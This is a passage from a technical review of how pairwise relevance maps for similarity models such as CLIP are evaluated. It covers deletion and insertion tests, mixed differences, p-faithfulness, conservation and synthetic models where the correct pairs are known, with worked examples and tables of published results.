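| Test | Integrated Jacobians | InteractionLIME | Interaction-CAM | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
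| Patch deletion (low is good) | 65.94 | 83.43 | 91.39 | 85.04 |
| Patch insertion (high is good) | 113.35 | 86.48 | 80.21 | 85.18 |
| Token deletion (low is good) | 4.32 | 4.05 | 7.86 | 7.52 |
| Token insertion (high is good) | 9.26 | 9.89 | 7.77 | 7.47 |

Integrated Jacobians, their own method, clearly did best on patches. The same was true for OpenAI's original CLIP, with a deletion area of 16.33 against 20.47 for a random order. Interaction-CAM, which Sammani and colleagues developed, is a simplified version of integrated Jacobians that takes the derivatives only at the actual input instead of averaging them over a line from the reference. On the LAION model, it ranked patches worse than a random order.

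InteractionLIME, which Joukovsky, Sammani and Deligiannis proposed in 2023, never looks inside the model. It masks random patches and tokens, records the scores, and fits the formula

ŷ = zᵀWz′ + c

where z and z′ mark each patch and token as present (1) or absent (0), and c is a constant. The fitted matrix W serves as the pairwise relevance map. On the LAION model, this map had the best token scores, but its patch scores were close to those of a random order.

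Changing only one input therefore reveals little about how well a method explains pairs. A test that changed only the captions would have ranked the InteractionLIME map first, although the same map barely identified which parts of the image mattered. On OpenAI's CLIP, the two leading methods almost tied on tokens, with deletion areas of 1.06 and 1.07, and InteractionLIME's weakness on patches was just as clear.

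Moeller and colleagues suggest that the sample was too small for the images. A caption has about ten tokens and an image about 200 patches, so W has about 2,000 entries. They fitted it to the scores of 1,000 masked pairs, half as many scores as entries. These may be enough to estimate ten token sums but not 200 patch sums. They also had to write their own version of InteractionLIME because no code was available, and they found it sensitive to its settings, so better tuning might improve the patch scores.

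To save computation, their own method assigns relevance to positions in the second-last hidden layer of each encoder, not to the original patches and words. By that layer, each position contains information from other positions, so deleting an input patch removes something slightly different from what the map describes. The good results suggest that positions still largely reflect their own patches, but this mismatch could have produced a poor result even if the relevance values were right for the hidden layer.

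### Changing both images together

Sammani and colleagues also ran each test with both images changing at once, which they call simultaneous evaluation. Each explanation consists of two heatmaps, one per image. At each step of the deletion test, they removed the 224 highest-ranked remaining pixels from each image and computed the cosine similarity between the two damaged images. The insertion test started from blurred images and restored the pixels in the same way.

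They adapted a third measure, average drop, which is how far the score falls when the test keeps only the regions that the explanation marks as relevant. A smaller drop is better. They used joint and one-sided versions of all three measures to compare 17 variants of explanation methods on five image models, using 2,000 ImageNet photographs.

The table shows some results for SimCLRv2, a model trained to give similar embeddings to altered versions of the same photograph. Pairwise Occlusion covers regions in both images at once, while Conditional Occlusion covers regions in just one. Smooth-Grad averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. Averaged Transforms averages them over different strengths of a change such as blurring. The table reports the version of Averaged Transforms that uses guided backpropagation, which reduces noise in gradients.

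| Explanation | Joint insertion (high is good) | Joint deletion (low is good) | One-sided deletion (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Occlusion | 0.757 | 0.632 | 0.278 |
| Conditional Occlusion | 0.781 | 0.748 | 0.217 |
| Smooth-Grad | 0.894 | 0.913 | 0.072 |
| Averaged Transforms | 0.901 | 0.915 | 0.075 |

The two deletion tests rank the 17 variants in nearly opposite orders, with a rank correlation of about −0.82 between their published scores. Pairwise Occlusion scores best on the joint test and worst on the one-sided test, while Smooth-Grad scores best on the one-sided test and second-worst on the joint test.

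Pairwise Occlusion also came first in joint deletion and last in one-sided deletion on two of the other models, but on MoCov3, a vision transformer, Conditional Occlusion came first in both. Sammani and colleagues summarise their results by averaging the joint and one-sided scores, which hides the disagreement between the two.

The joint scores of Averaged Transforms are also hard to reconcile, since it has the best insertion score of the 17 and the worst deletion score. The deletion score is the average cosine over the curve, and a cosine cannot exceed 1, so the average over the second half of the deletion must be at least 0.83. The model therefore still computes a high similarity for two images that have lost most of their pixels.

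Sammani and colleagues attribute slow declines of this kind to the context that remains in both images, which the model can still use to match them. But the two images may also match because they contain the same kind of damage, like the two grey images in the earlier example.

The average drop results give some support to the second explanation. For Averaged Transforms without guided backpropagation, keeping only the marked regions in both images lowers the score by 0.043, while keeping only the marked regions in one image and leaving the other intact lowers it by 0.929. If the marked regions preserved the photograph's recognisable content, the reduced image should also match the intact one. It hardly does, so the similarity between the two reduced images probably comes largely from their altered appearance.

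Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score removes some of this effect, because shared damage raises both scores. The difference is 0.125 for Pairwise Occlusion and −0.014 for Averaged Transforms with guided backpropagation. The correction is rough because the two tests can use different fill-ins.

Pairwise Occlusion gives every pixel in a covered rectangle the same value, so it cannot rank the pixels within a rectangle. This may explain its weak one-sided results. Sammani and colleagues argue that these ties create flat stretches in the curve and worsen the score.

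A joint test in this form would not detect wrong pairs even without these problems. Maps A, B and C produce identical heatmaps, so the tester deletes the same features in the same order for each. The scores of the damaged pairs contain information about which features match, but the test never compares it with the entries of R.

### Keeping an object and its counterpart

Hamilton, Lundberg and colleagues (2021), in *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning*, use the entries of R to choose what to keep. Their test applies to two photographs that contain an object of the same class:

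1. Select the object in the first photograph, using an outline drawn by a person.
2. For each location j in the second photograph, add up the relevance of its pairs with the selected object: aⱼ = Σ_{i∈Q} Rᵢⱼ, where Q is the set of locations the object covers.
3. Keep the locations with the highest values of aⱼ and hide the rest of the second photograph. The kept area is as large as the annotated object there.
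4. Hide everything except the selected object in the first photograph.
5. Measure the cosine similarity of the two altered photographs. A high value is good.

This test can distinguish the three maps because the sum in step 2 covers only one object's rows. If the tester selects the dog, map A leads to the dog in the second photograph, and the remaining score is 2. Map B leads to the ball, and the remaining score is 0. Map C gives the dog and the ball equal relevance, so it doesn't determine which one to select.

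Hamilton and colleagues used photographs from Pascal VOC, a dataset with outlined objects. They paired each validation photograph with the most similar training photograph that contained an object of the chosen class. They measured similarity by closeness in the embeddings of MoCo v2, one of the four encoders they tested.

The comparison covered six methods. LIME and Kernel SHAP hide random superpixels, which are small regions of similar colour, in both photographs and fit a formula with a term for each pair of superpixels. SBSM hides square windows in both photographs. SAM multiplies the network's internal features at one location by those at another, and IG SAM and Kernel SAM are refinements of SAM.

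| Encoder | SBSM | SAM | IG SAM | Kernel SAM | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| MoCo v2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| VGG11 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

On ResNet-50, all six methods score between 0.74 and 0.77. Hamilton and colleagues report standard errors far below the precision of the table, so the differences are not sampling noise. But they report no score for a randomly chosen counterpart, so it is unclear how good 0.74 is. Four of the methods would barely beat chance if a random region of the same size scored 0.73, but if it scored 0.30, all six would be finding good counterparts and the gap of 0.03 would matter little.

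Random regions may well score fairly high. The second photograph is the closest available match, so its background may resemble the first photograph too. Hiding most of both photographs can also make them more alike. On ResNet-50, SBSM ties with SAM even though SBSM's regions overlap less with the annotated objects, which suggests that the score is not very sensitive to the region chosen.

The same six methods differ more on the paper's test for single heatmaps, which blurs the top 30% of pixels in one photograph and measures the drop in similarity. On ResNet-50, the drop is 0.07 for SAM and 0.14 for LIME.

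LIME and Kernel SHAP tie for the lead on all four encoders, and do so again with photographs from MS COCO. Both methods select from the same kind of superpixels, which tend to follow the edges of objects, while SAM works on the coarser grid of the network's features. Their lead may therefore come partly from the shape of the region they keep rather than from better estimates of which locations match.

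Several controls would make the scores easier to interpret. A random region of the same size and shape would give the score expected by chance, and the annotated object in the second photograph would give a reference for a good match. The tester could also choose the region using the column sums of the whole map, ignoring which object was selected. If this worked equally well, the test would provide no evidence that the methods match particular objects.

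Even with these controls, the test covers only part of R. It leaves out the rows outside the selected object, and within the object's rows it uses only the locations with the highest sums. A map could have wrong values everywhere else, including all its negative entries, and still get the best score.

Relying on a human outline also limits the test, because the outline may leave out features the model used. In the earlier photographs of horses with matching watermarks, an annotator would outline the horse. Hiding everything else would remove the watermarks that produced the original score, so the test would compare the maps on a part of the image the model had largely ignored.

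### Choosing subsets by their predicted score

Baniecki and colleagues avoid annotations by letting the explanation predict the score of every possible masked pair. In their method, FIxLIP, the constant e₀, the feature values eᵢ and the pair values eᵢⱼ give a prediction for any set S of remaining patches and tokens:

ŷ(S) = e₀ + Σ_{i∈S} eᵢ + Σ_{{i,j}⊆S} eᵢⱼ

For each number of remaining features, the insertion curve uses the subset with the highest score predicted by the explanation, and the deletion curve uses the subset with the lowest. The tester runs CLIP on both subsets and plots the actual scores. The result is the area between the two curves, which is large if the actual scores are high for the insertion subsets and low for the deletion subsets.

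The best subset of one size may not contain the best subset of a smaller size. Suppose a patch with a logo raises the score by 3 on its own. Another patch, which shows a dog, and the word "dog" raise the score by 5 when both are present, but neither raises it alone. The table shows the subsets selected using a perfectly accurate explanation.

| Features kept | Highest-scoring subset | Score | Lowest-scoring subset | Score |
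|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 | None | 0 |
| 1 | Logo | 3 | Dog patch | 0 |
| 2 | Dog patch and "dog" | 5 | Logo and dog patch | 3 |
| 3 | All | 8 | All | 8 |

The logo is the best single feature but does not belong to the best pair. An ordinary insertion test only adds features, so it could not remove the logo once it had been added. When the horizontal axis shows the fraction of features kept, the area between the curves is 1.67.

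Finding the best subset is much harder for real inputs. An image of 196 patches and a caption of 30 tokens together have more than 10⁶⁶ subsets that contain exactly half of the features. Baniecki and colleagues therefore use a greedy search, which makes the best available choice at each step instead of checking every combination.

A greedy search, which adds one feature at a time, can miss features that are useful only together. In the example, the search starts with the logo. Neither of the other features then raises the predicted score on its own, so the search adds one of them arbitrarily and reaches a score of 3 instead of 5. The area falls from 1.67 to 1, although the explanation is perfectly accurate. A low area may therefore reflect the search as well as the explanation.

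The test separates the three maps in the dog-and-ball example. The curves can differ only when two of the four features remain. The table shows the actual scores at that point, averaged over subsets that a map rates equally.

| Map | Subset rated highest | Subset rated lowest | Area between curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B (dog matched with ball) | 0 | 1 | −0.25 |
| C (evenly spread) | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

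Map B gets a negative area because it rates non-matching pairs highest. Map C still gets a positive area because it correctly predicts that two features from the same photograph add nothing to the score. A positive area alone is therefore weak evidence that a map has identified the right pairs.

On 1,000 image-caption pairs from MS COCO, FIxLIP outperformed first-order explanations, while integrated Jacobians, which Baniecki and colleagues call XCLIP, did poorly. This seems to conflict with the strong results that Moeller and colleagues report for the same method, but the two tests ask different things of a map. The difference becomes clear if the encoders are linear. Let u₀ and v₀ be the embeddings of the blank image and the blank caption, and let each patch add uᵢ and each token vⱼ. The score of the remaining features is then

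u₀ · v₀ + Σᵢ uᵢ · v₀ + Σⱼ u₀ · vⱼ + Σᵢⱼ uᵢ · vⱼ

The two sums in the middle are main effects, which arise because a blank input still has an embedding that a single patch or token can match. FIxLIP assigns these effects separate values. Integrated Jacobians estimate only the last sum, because subtracting the scores with the reference inputs cancels the other terms. Subsets chosen using a map without main effects can therefore be poor even if all its pair values are correct.

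The logo example shows how large the penalty can be. The correct R has one non-zero entry, 5 for the dog patch and the word "dog", and contains no information about the logo. When R is used alone, all single features get the same predicted score, and the area, again averaged over ties, falls from 1.67 for the full explanation to 0.67. Integrated Jacobians could therefore produce their weak result even if their map of pairs is accurate.

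FIxLIP also has an advantage because it is fitted to the scores of masked image-caption pairs and then tested on other masked pairs. Integrated Jacobians never use masked inputs. If masking makes CLIP behave unusually, FIxLIP can learn that behaviour and score better on the test as a result.

A fairer comparison of the pairs would give every method the same main effects and let only the cross-input entries differ. Running FIxLIP without its cross-input entries would show how much of its score depends on them.

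Like the deletion test for one input, this test does not check the size of the relevance values. Doubling every value in an accurate explanation would not change which subsets are chosen, so the result would be the same.

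## Predicting the score of masked pairs and checking the sums

To check the size of the relevance values, a tester has to compare a number the map predicts with one the model returns. The comparison can use a single pair of features, many random masks, or the sum of the whole map.

### The mixed difference for one pair

The mixed difference isolates a pair by combining four scores, which cancels the effect of the other pairs that disappear with its two features. For feature i of the first input and feature j′ of the second, it is

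v(all) − v(without i) − v(without j′) + v(without both)

where v is the model's score after masking. This equals the two separate drops minus the drop when both features are missing. The table applies it to "dogs chase cats" and "puppies sleep".

| Pair | Drop without the first word | Drop without "puppies" | Drop without both | Mixed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs, puppies | 4 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
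| cats, puppies | 2 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| chase, puppies | 0 | 7 | 6 | 1 |

Unlike the joint drops, the mixed differences match the entries of R exactly. To see why, write the score as

v = g(m) + h(m′) + Σᵢⱼ Rᵢⱼ mᵢ m′ⱼ

where m and m′ are the masks, with 1 for a feature that is present and 0 for one that is absent. The function g can be anything that depends on the first mask alone, and h anything that depends on the second alone. The value of g is the same in v(all) and v(without j′), which have opposite signs, and the same in the other two scores, so g cancels. So does h. Every entry of R except Rᵢⱼ cancels in the same way. The mixed difference equals Rᵢⱼ for every pair, regardless of which other features are present, exactly when the score has this form, meaning that the part that depends on both inputs is bilinear in the masks.

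The calculation is cheap for a similarity model. Since the score is a dot product, the mixed difference factorises:

(φ(x) − φ(x without i)) · (φ′(x′) − φ′(x′ without j′))

Here φ and φ′ are the two encoders. A tester encodes each input once intact and once with each feature removed in turn, then multiplies each change in one input's encoding by each change in the other's. For 196 patches and 30 tokens, 228 encodings give the mixed differences of all 5,880 pairs. Each input loses at most one feature, so the tester rarely has to compare two nearly blank inputs.

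The same factorisation works for the cosine if the embeddings are first scaled to length one, but the cosine is not bilinear in the masks even when the encoder is linear. In the example, the vectors for "cats" and "sleep" are at right angles, so their entry in R is 0. The cosine is 0.949 for the intact sentences, 0.894 without "cats", 0.990 without "sleep" and 1 with both removed. The mixed difference is therefore 0.06. The two words interact because removing either one changes the length of an embedding, and the cosine divides by that length.

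### Redundant features

Suppose two patches of an image each show enough of a dog to match the word "dog" in the caption. The score is 1 if the word and at least one of the patches are present, and 0 otherwise:

v = max(m₁, m₂) · m₁′

The mixed difference for patch 1 and the word depends on whether patch 2 is visible.

| | All | Without patch 1 | Without the word | Without both | Mixed difference |
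|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 2 present | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch 2 absent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When everything else is present, the value for patch 1 and the word is 0, and by symmetry so is the value for patch 2 and the word. A map of these values would be empty, although the whole score comes from matching the dog to the word. Averaging over the presence and absence of the other patch gives each pair 1/2.

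Both answers are correct, because 0 is the effect of hiding patch 1 while patch 2 is visible, and 1/2 is patch 1's average contribution. But a tester who checks a map of averages against mixed differences at the original inputs will reject the map wherever features are redundant. Such redundancy is probably common in images, because neighbouring patches often show parts of the same object.

A tester can detect the problem by hiding some other features and recomputing the mixed difference. If the result changes, no single number describes the pair in every context, and the tester has to decide which contexts matter.

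### Predicting the scores of random masks

Baniecki and colleagues make that decision explicit with the parameter p, the probability that a feature stays visible. If S is the set of visible features, N the number of features in both inputs together, and ŷ(S) the score that an explanation predicts, their measure of p-faithfulness is

F_p = Σ_S p^|S| (1 − p)^(N−|S|) (v(S) − ŷ(S))²

Despite its name, F_p is an error, so lower is better. The two factors with p give the probability of drawing S at random, so F_p is the average squared error over random masks. Every mask has the same weight at p = 0.5, and a higher p gives more weight to masks that hide little.

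FIxLIP chooses the values that minimise this error. If the fit includes all pairs, a pair's value is its mixed difference averaged over random contexts. In the redundant-patch example, that average is 1 − p, so the pair of patch 1 and the word gets 0.3 at p = 0.7 and 0.7 at p = 0.3. Two faithful maps can therefore contain very different values, which makes a published value hard to interpret without its p.

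The full formula for the example at p = 0.5 is

ŷ = −1/8 + (m₁ + m₂ + m₁′)/4 + (m₁m₁′ + m₂m₁′ − m₁m₂)/2

Each of the eight predictions is wrong by 1/8, so F_p is 1/64, or about 0.016. Dividing F_p by the variance of the true scores and subtracting the result from 1 gives R², the share of the variation that the explanation accounts for, which is 0.93 here. The remaining 7% comes from an interaction of all three features, which no map of pairs can represent.

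Summing over all masks is impossible for real inputs, so Baniecki and colleagues estimate these measures from 1,000 random masks for each image-caption pair. They report R² only for methods whose values are on the scale of the score. For the others, they use Spearman's rank correlation between predicted and actual scores, which measures how well an explanation orders the masked pairs. The rank correlation stays the same if every predicted score doubles, so unlike squared error and R², it does not check the size of the predictions.

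Baniecki and colleagues combined every masked image with every masked caption, which made running the model more than 20 times faster and the whole explanation about 5 times faster. This let them use about 2.1 million (2²¹) scores per explanation. Shapley interactions weight the masks differently and do not allow the same shortcut. A version based on them took a similar time with about 131,000 scores.

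The combined scores are not independent, because many of them share a masked image or caption. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the estimated error is still correct on average and bound its variance. Combining 1,000 masked images with 1,000 masked captions gives a million scores, but in the worst case the estimate is only as precise as one from 500 independently drawn pairs.

On MS COCO with the smaller of two CLIP models, the first-order methods GAME and Grad-ECLIP, along with integrated Jacobians, reached rank correlations of about 0.5. Each version of FIxLIP did best on masks drawn with its own p, while the version with Shapley interactions did well across the different kinds of masks. The test used the 1,000 image-caption pairs with the highest model scores, so the results may not apply to poor matches.

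A correlation of this kind depends on both main effects and pair effects, and the main effects can dominate. For the dog-and-ball photographs, map B matches each object with the wrong one, yet the Pearson correlation between its predicted scores and the true scores is 0.46 at p = 0.3, 0.67 at p = 0.5 and 0.82 at p = 0.7. Map B does this well because it correctly predicts that hiding any object lowers the score on average. The test reveals less about which features match as the masked inputs get closer to the originals.

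Integrated Jacobians have the opposite problem because they leave out main effects, so a correlation of 0.5 is not evidence for or against their map of pairs.

A tester can use the grid of masked images and masked captions to separate main effects from pair effects. From each score, the tester subtracts the average for its masked image and the average for its masked caption, then adds back the overall average. This removes everything that depends on only one of the inputs. The tester does the same with the predicted scores and correlates what remains of the two sets. In the dog-and-ball example, the correct map has a correlation of 1 at every p, map B has 0, and map C, which spreads the relevance evenly, has 0.71. This is a proposal rather than an established benchmark, but it needs no further runs of the model.

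### Scoring an explanation on what it was fitted to

FIxLIP minimises the error that F_p measures, so its lead on F_p partly reflects the choice of measure. How much this matters depends on what the fit may have learned.

The simplest concern is that the explanation has memorised the masks used to fit it. Testing it on new masks can settle this, as Baniecki and colleagues do. Memorisation is also unlikely with the smaller CLIP model, because the method fits only 1,771 values to about 2.1 million scores for an image of 49 patches and a caption of ten tokens. But when the scores come from a grid, a tester should hold out whole masked images and captions. Holding out individual scores would leave the same masked image in both the fitting and the test data. Short captions limit how many masked captions can be held out, since ten tokens have only 1,024 possible masks.

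Baniecki and colleagues also scored each version on masks drawn with a different p, because fresh masks from the same distribution cannot show whether the values depend on how much of the input is hidden. The version fitted at p = 0.7 predicted scores at p = 0.3 much better than the version fitted at p = 0.3 predicted scores at p = 0.7. They see this as a reason to prefer a high p, because heavily masked inputs are unlike anything the model normally processes. The asymmetry supports that choice for CLIP on MS COCO, but both sets of masks use the same fill-in values.

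The more important possibility is that FIxLIP has learned how CLIP responds to masking itself, which could be tested by changing the masking method. Besides the attention mask, Baniecki and colleagues mention deleting words or replacing them with an "unknown" token. A tester could fit the explanation with one of these three methods and use it to predict the scores produced with another. If the predictions remain good, the values describe how the score depends on the words. If they become much less accurate, that would suggest the fit partly describes the mask.

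Such a test would also be fairer to integrated Jacobians. A map that correctly describes the difference from their black reference image may poorly predict the effect of masking with FIxLIP's average colour. Each method should therefore be tested with its own fill-in as well as the others'.

Random masking also almost never produces the intact pair, whose score the explanation is supposed to explain. With 226 features and p = 0.7, the chance of drawing it is about 1 in 10³⁵. An explanation can have a low average error and still be wrong about the intact pair, so a tester should check that pair separately.

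### The fit at the explained pair and at its neighbours

An earlier method for black-box similarity models measures exactly this. Ramamurthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2022), in *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners*, approximate the model near a pair of inputs with a simpler formula, called a surrogate. Their surrogate predicts a distance, which is low when the inputs are similar:

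d(x, y) = (x − y)ᵀ A (x − y)

For text, x and y record which words each sentence contains, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. The matrix A has one entry per pair of words, and the fit allows only matrices that can never produce a negative distance. Multiplying out the formula gives

xᵀAx + yᵀAy − 2xᵀAy

The last term, like R, joins words of the first sentence to words of the second. The first two terms join words within the same sentence, and all three must use the same matrix.

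A word that occurs in both sentences cancels in x − y and receives no relevance. For "A man is playing a harp" and "A man is playing a keyboard", which have a distance of 0.38, only "harp" and "keyboard" have non-zero entries. Each adds to the distance, but a negative entry for the pair partly offsets this, presumably because both are musical instruments. The map therefore explains why the sentences differ but omits the match between "man" and "man", which a map of similarity should show.

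Ramamurthy and colleagues compare their surrogate with JSLIME, an earlier method from Hamilton and colleagues that uses a bilinear surrogate, xᵀAy, with no restrictions on A. JSLIME has nearly the same form as InteractionLIME. They also compare their surrogate with LIME using a linear formula, which has no pairs, and with a version of their own that keeps only the diagonal of A.

Two measures assess the fit, and lower values are better for both. *Infidelity* is the average absolute difference between the model's distance and the surrogate's prediction at the explained pair itself. *Generalised infidelity* predicts the original pair's distance using the surrogate fitted to the nearest other pair in the test set. The data are iris flower measurements, records from a US survey of medical expenditure (MEPS), and the STSb sentences.

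| Data and measure | Distance form, full A | Distance form, diagonal A | Linear LIME | Bilinear JSLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, explained pair | 0.100 | 0.187 | 0.122 | 0.026 |
| Iris, neighbour's surrogate | 0.676 | 0.922 | 1.093 | 1.208 |
| MEPS, explained pair | 0.027 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.016 |
| MEPS, neighbour's surrogate | 0.178 | 0.140 | 0.192 | 0.150 |
| STSb, explained pair | 0.001 | 0.077 | 0.169 | 0.000 |
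| STSb, neighbour's surrogate | 0.245 | 0.257 | 0.462 | 0.321 |

The bilinear surrogate fits best at the explained pair on all three datasets, but on Iris it has the largest error when applied to a neighbouring pair. The model's distances on Iris lie between 0 and 1, so its average error of 1.208 means many predictions fall outside that range. Ramamurthy and colleagues suspect that JSLIME overfits because nothing restricts its matrix. The MEPS results fit this explanation less well, since JSLIME beats the full distance form there and comes close to the diagonal one.

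An error of 0.000 at the explained pair is much weaker evidence than it looks. Ramamurthy and colleagues fitted their own surrogates for sentences to neighbourhoods of only ten perturbed pairs. A bilinear map between two sentences of six different words each has 36 entries. If JSLIME also had about ten scores to fit, countless matrices would reproduce all of them exactly, and most would match the wrong words.

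Generalised infidelity has the opposite weakness of being too strict. The nearest pair of sentences usually contains different words, and a map for "harp" and "keyboard" has no values for them. A map could therefore fail even if it were entirely faithful to its own pair. The measure makes more sense for MEPS, where every patient has the same features.

Testing the surrogate on new masks of the explained pair, as in the FIxLIP experiments, avoids both problems. The surrogate must predict scores it was not fitted to, and the features stay the same.

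Ramamurthy and colleagues also had 41 people predict whether the model would rate two sentences as similar, somewhat similar or dissimilar. Participants predicted significantly better with the full distance form than with the diagonal one. This tests whether an explanation helps people predict the score, but it provides little evidence about pairs, because participants saw the surrogate's own prediction and a list of the words with the largest row sums, and never saw which words the map had paired. One participant wrote that they simply chose the answer the explanation gave.

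### Conservation

Conservation means that the relevance values sum to the score, or to a stated score difference. Eberle and colleagues proved that BiLRP has this property for rectifier networks without biases. Rectifiers set negative values to zero, and biases are constants that a network adds regardless of its input.

The argument has two steps. In each layer, LRP divides a neuron's relevance into shares that add up to 1, so the heatmap for embedding dimension m sums to φₘ(x), the value of that dimension. Adding up BiLRP's products of these heatmaps then gives

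Σᵢⱼ Rᵢⱼ = Σₘ (Σᵢ Rᵢₘ)(Σⱼ R′ⱼₘ) = Σₘ φₘ(x) φₘ(x′) = y(x, x′)

A bias breaks the first step because some of the relevance goes to the bias instead of to input features. Suppose the encoder for "dogs chase cats" and "puppies sleep" adds 1 to the first number of every embedding. The embeddings become (4, 1) and (3, 0), and the score rises from 6 to 12. The words still interact as before, so the correct entries of R still sum to 6. The other 6 comes from the bias interacting with words and with itself, so a test that required a sum of 12 would reject a correct map.

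Vasileiou and Eberle identify further sources of lost relevance in transformers: attention, which mixes information from different tokens; layer normalisation, which rescales a token's values; and GELU, a smooth alternative to the rectifier. Hessian × Product does not conserve relevance in these models. For BiLRP, they treat the attention weights and the normalisation divisor as constants during the backward pass, and pass relevance through GELU in proportion to the activations. This largely restores conservation, and they attribute the remaining gap to biases.

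The repair also shows that a correct sum guarantees little. A word may affect the score by changing the attention weights on other words. Treating those weights as constants improves the sum but leaves this influence out of the relevance calculation. Vasileiou and Eberle point out that BiLRP also did better than Hessian × Product in their other tests. This gives the repair some support, but the two methods differ in several ways, so the comparison does not show that conservation itself made the maps better.

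*The right target for integrated Jacobians.* These maps sum to the four-score difference given earlier, not to the score itself. For inputs a and b with references r and s, that difference is the product of the two changes in the embeddings:

(φ(a) − φ(r)) · (φ′(b) − φ′(s)) = f(a, b) − f(r, b) − f(a, s) + f(r, s)

This is the mixed difference again, with all the features of each input removed at once. In the example with the bias, an empty sentence has the embedding (1, 0), and the four scores are 12, 3, 4 and 1. The difference is 12 − 3 − 4 + 1 = 6, the correct sum for the word pairs. A conservation test for integrated Jacobians must use this difference as its target, computed with the same references as the map. Comparing the sum with f(a, b) alone would measure how similar the references are to the inputs.

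Hamilton and colleagues derive the same correction for SAM when the similarity is a dot product of features averaged over all locations. If xᵢ and yⱼ are the features at two locations and aᵢ and bⱼ those of the background images, each entry is proportional to

xᵢ · yⱼ − aᵢ · yⱼ − xᵢ · bⱼ + aᵢ · bⱼ

With the cosine, this formula no longer gives the Shapley-Taylor values, which are the pair values that their method aims for.

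Hamilton and colleagues call a violation of conservation *inefficiency*. For second-order methods, they compare the sum of the values with the similarity of the intact photographs minus that of two blurred ones. The sum includes values for single features and for pairs within one photograph if the method assigns them. The table shows the average difference between the two quantities on Pascal VOC.

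| Encoder | LIME | Kernel SHAP | SAM | IG SAM | Kernel SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| MoCo v2 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| VGG11 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Better conservation did not lead to better matches in the task of finding an object's counterpart in the other photograph. LIME's gap is 6 to 14 times as large as Kernel SHAP's, yet the two methods tied on all four encoders.

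Kernel SHAP also has little chance of failing this check, because its regression gives a weight of 10⁸ to the constraints that make the values sum correctly. A gap of 0.01 therefore shows that the software solved the regression properly. LIME has no such constraint, and a penalty shrinks its values towards zero. It also fills hidden regions with the average colour instead of a blur. If the check used blurred photographs for LIME too, part of its gap may come from measuring against the wrong target.

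The blank inputs can also make the target sum odd. In the earlier example with grey images, the intact photographs had a cosine of 0.91 and the two blanks had a cosine of 1. To pass the test of Hamilton and colleagues perfectly, a map would have to sum to the difference, −0.09, even though the photographs are very similar.

The redundant patches show that the map with the best predictions may not have the correct sum. The table compares FIxLIP at p = 0.5 with the Shapley-Taylor values, which Kernel SHAP estimates. The error is the mean squared error over all eight masks.

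| | FIxLIP | Shapley-Taylor |
|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 and the word | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Patch 2 and the word | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Patch 1 and patch 2 | −0.50 | −0.33 |
| Each feature alone | 0.25 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Squared error | 0.016 | 0.042 |

The score rises by 1 between the blank and the intact pair, so only the Shapley-Taylor values have the correct sum. But their squared error is more than twice as large, and their sum is correct only when it includes the negative value for the two patches. The entries in R, which pair a patch with the word, sum to 1.33, so a tester who looked only at R would find a violation that the full explanation does not have.

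A map can have the correct sum even when its pairs are wrong, as maps A, B and C showed. Conservation is one equation for the whole map, so it leaves 5,879 of the 5,880 entries free. Even a random map can be multiplied by a constant to make it sum to the score, provided its original sum is not zero.

There is also a systematic way to produce such maps from two ordinary heatmaps. Take the marginal relevances of the words in the original example without a bias, which are 4, 0 and 2 for the first sentence and 7 and −1 for the second. Multiply each value from the first by each value from the second and divide by the score of 6:

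| | puppies | sleep |
|---|---|---|
| dogs | 4.67 | −0.67 |
| chase | 0 | 0 |
| cats | 2.33 | −0.33 |

This map sums to 6, and all its row and column sums are correct. However, it contains no more information about which words match than the two heatmaps do. It misses both non-zero pairs of "chase" and shows a negative relation between "dogs" and "sleep" where none exists.

Applying the four-score formula to groups of words exposes the error. The map assigns a total of −1 to the pairs that join "dogs" and "cats" to "sleep". The score is 6 with all words present, 0 without "dogs" and "cats", 7 without "sleep", and 1 without any of the three. The mixed difference is 6 − 0 − 7 + 1 = 0, so the map is wrong about this group. For an image and a caption, a tester could divide the image into nine regions and the caption into five phrases, then make 45 separate checks instead of a single check of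 the total.

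## Models built so that the correct pairs are known

A tester who builds a similarity model, or controls what it learns, can know which pairs should produce its score and compare every entry of R with them. But the tester must also make sure that the finished network works as intended, which is difficult.

### Counting matching digits

Eberle and colleagues wrote a simple program that counts the matches between two random sequences of six digits. The matching pairs form the true map. They then trained a neural network to give the same counts and applied several explanation methods to it.

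Each digit enters the network as a vector of ten non-negative numbers. The vectors of different digits are correlated, which keeps the task from being too easy. The input is six of these vectors placed end to end, or 60 numbers. Two hidden layers of 100 units and a top layer of 50 turn this input into an embedding, and the dot product of two embeddings is the predicted number of matches. After 10,000 training steps, the error was 10⁻³. If this is the mean squared error, the predictions are typically off by about 0.03.

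Two digits probably don't need to be in the same position to match. With random digits, an embedding of 50 numbers could not count same-position matches with a mean squared error below about 0.05.

The explanation of two such inputs has 60 × 60 entries. Adding up the 100 entries that belong to each pair of digits gives a 6 × 6 map. To compare this map R with the true map T, Eberle and colleagues used the cosine similarity of the two:

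cos(R, T) = Σᵢⱼ Rᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ / (√(Σᵢⱼ Rᵢⱼ²) · √(Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ²))

The average cosine similarity (ACS) is the mean of this value over many examples. A value of 1 means the two maps are the same apart from their scale. The following table shows an invented map for the sequences "3 7" and "7 5", which have one match.

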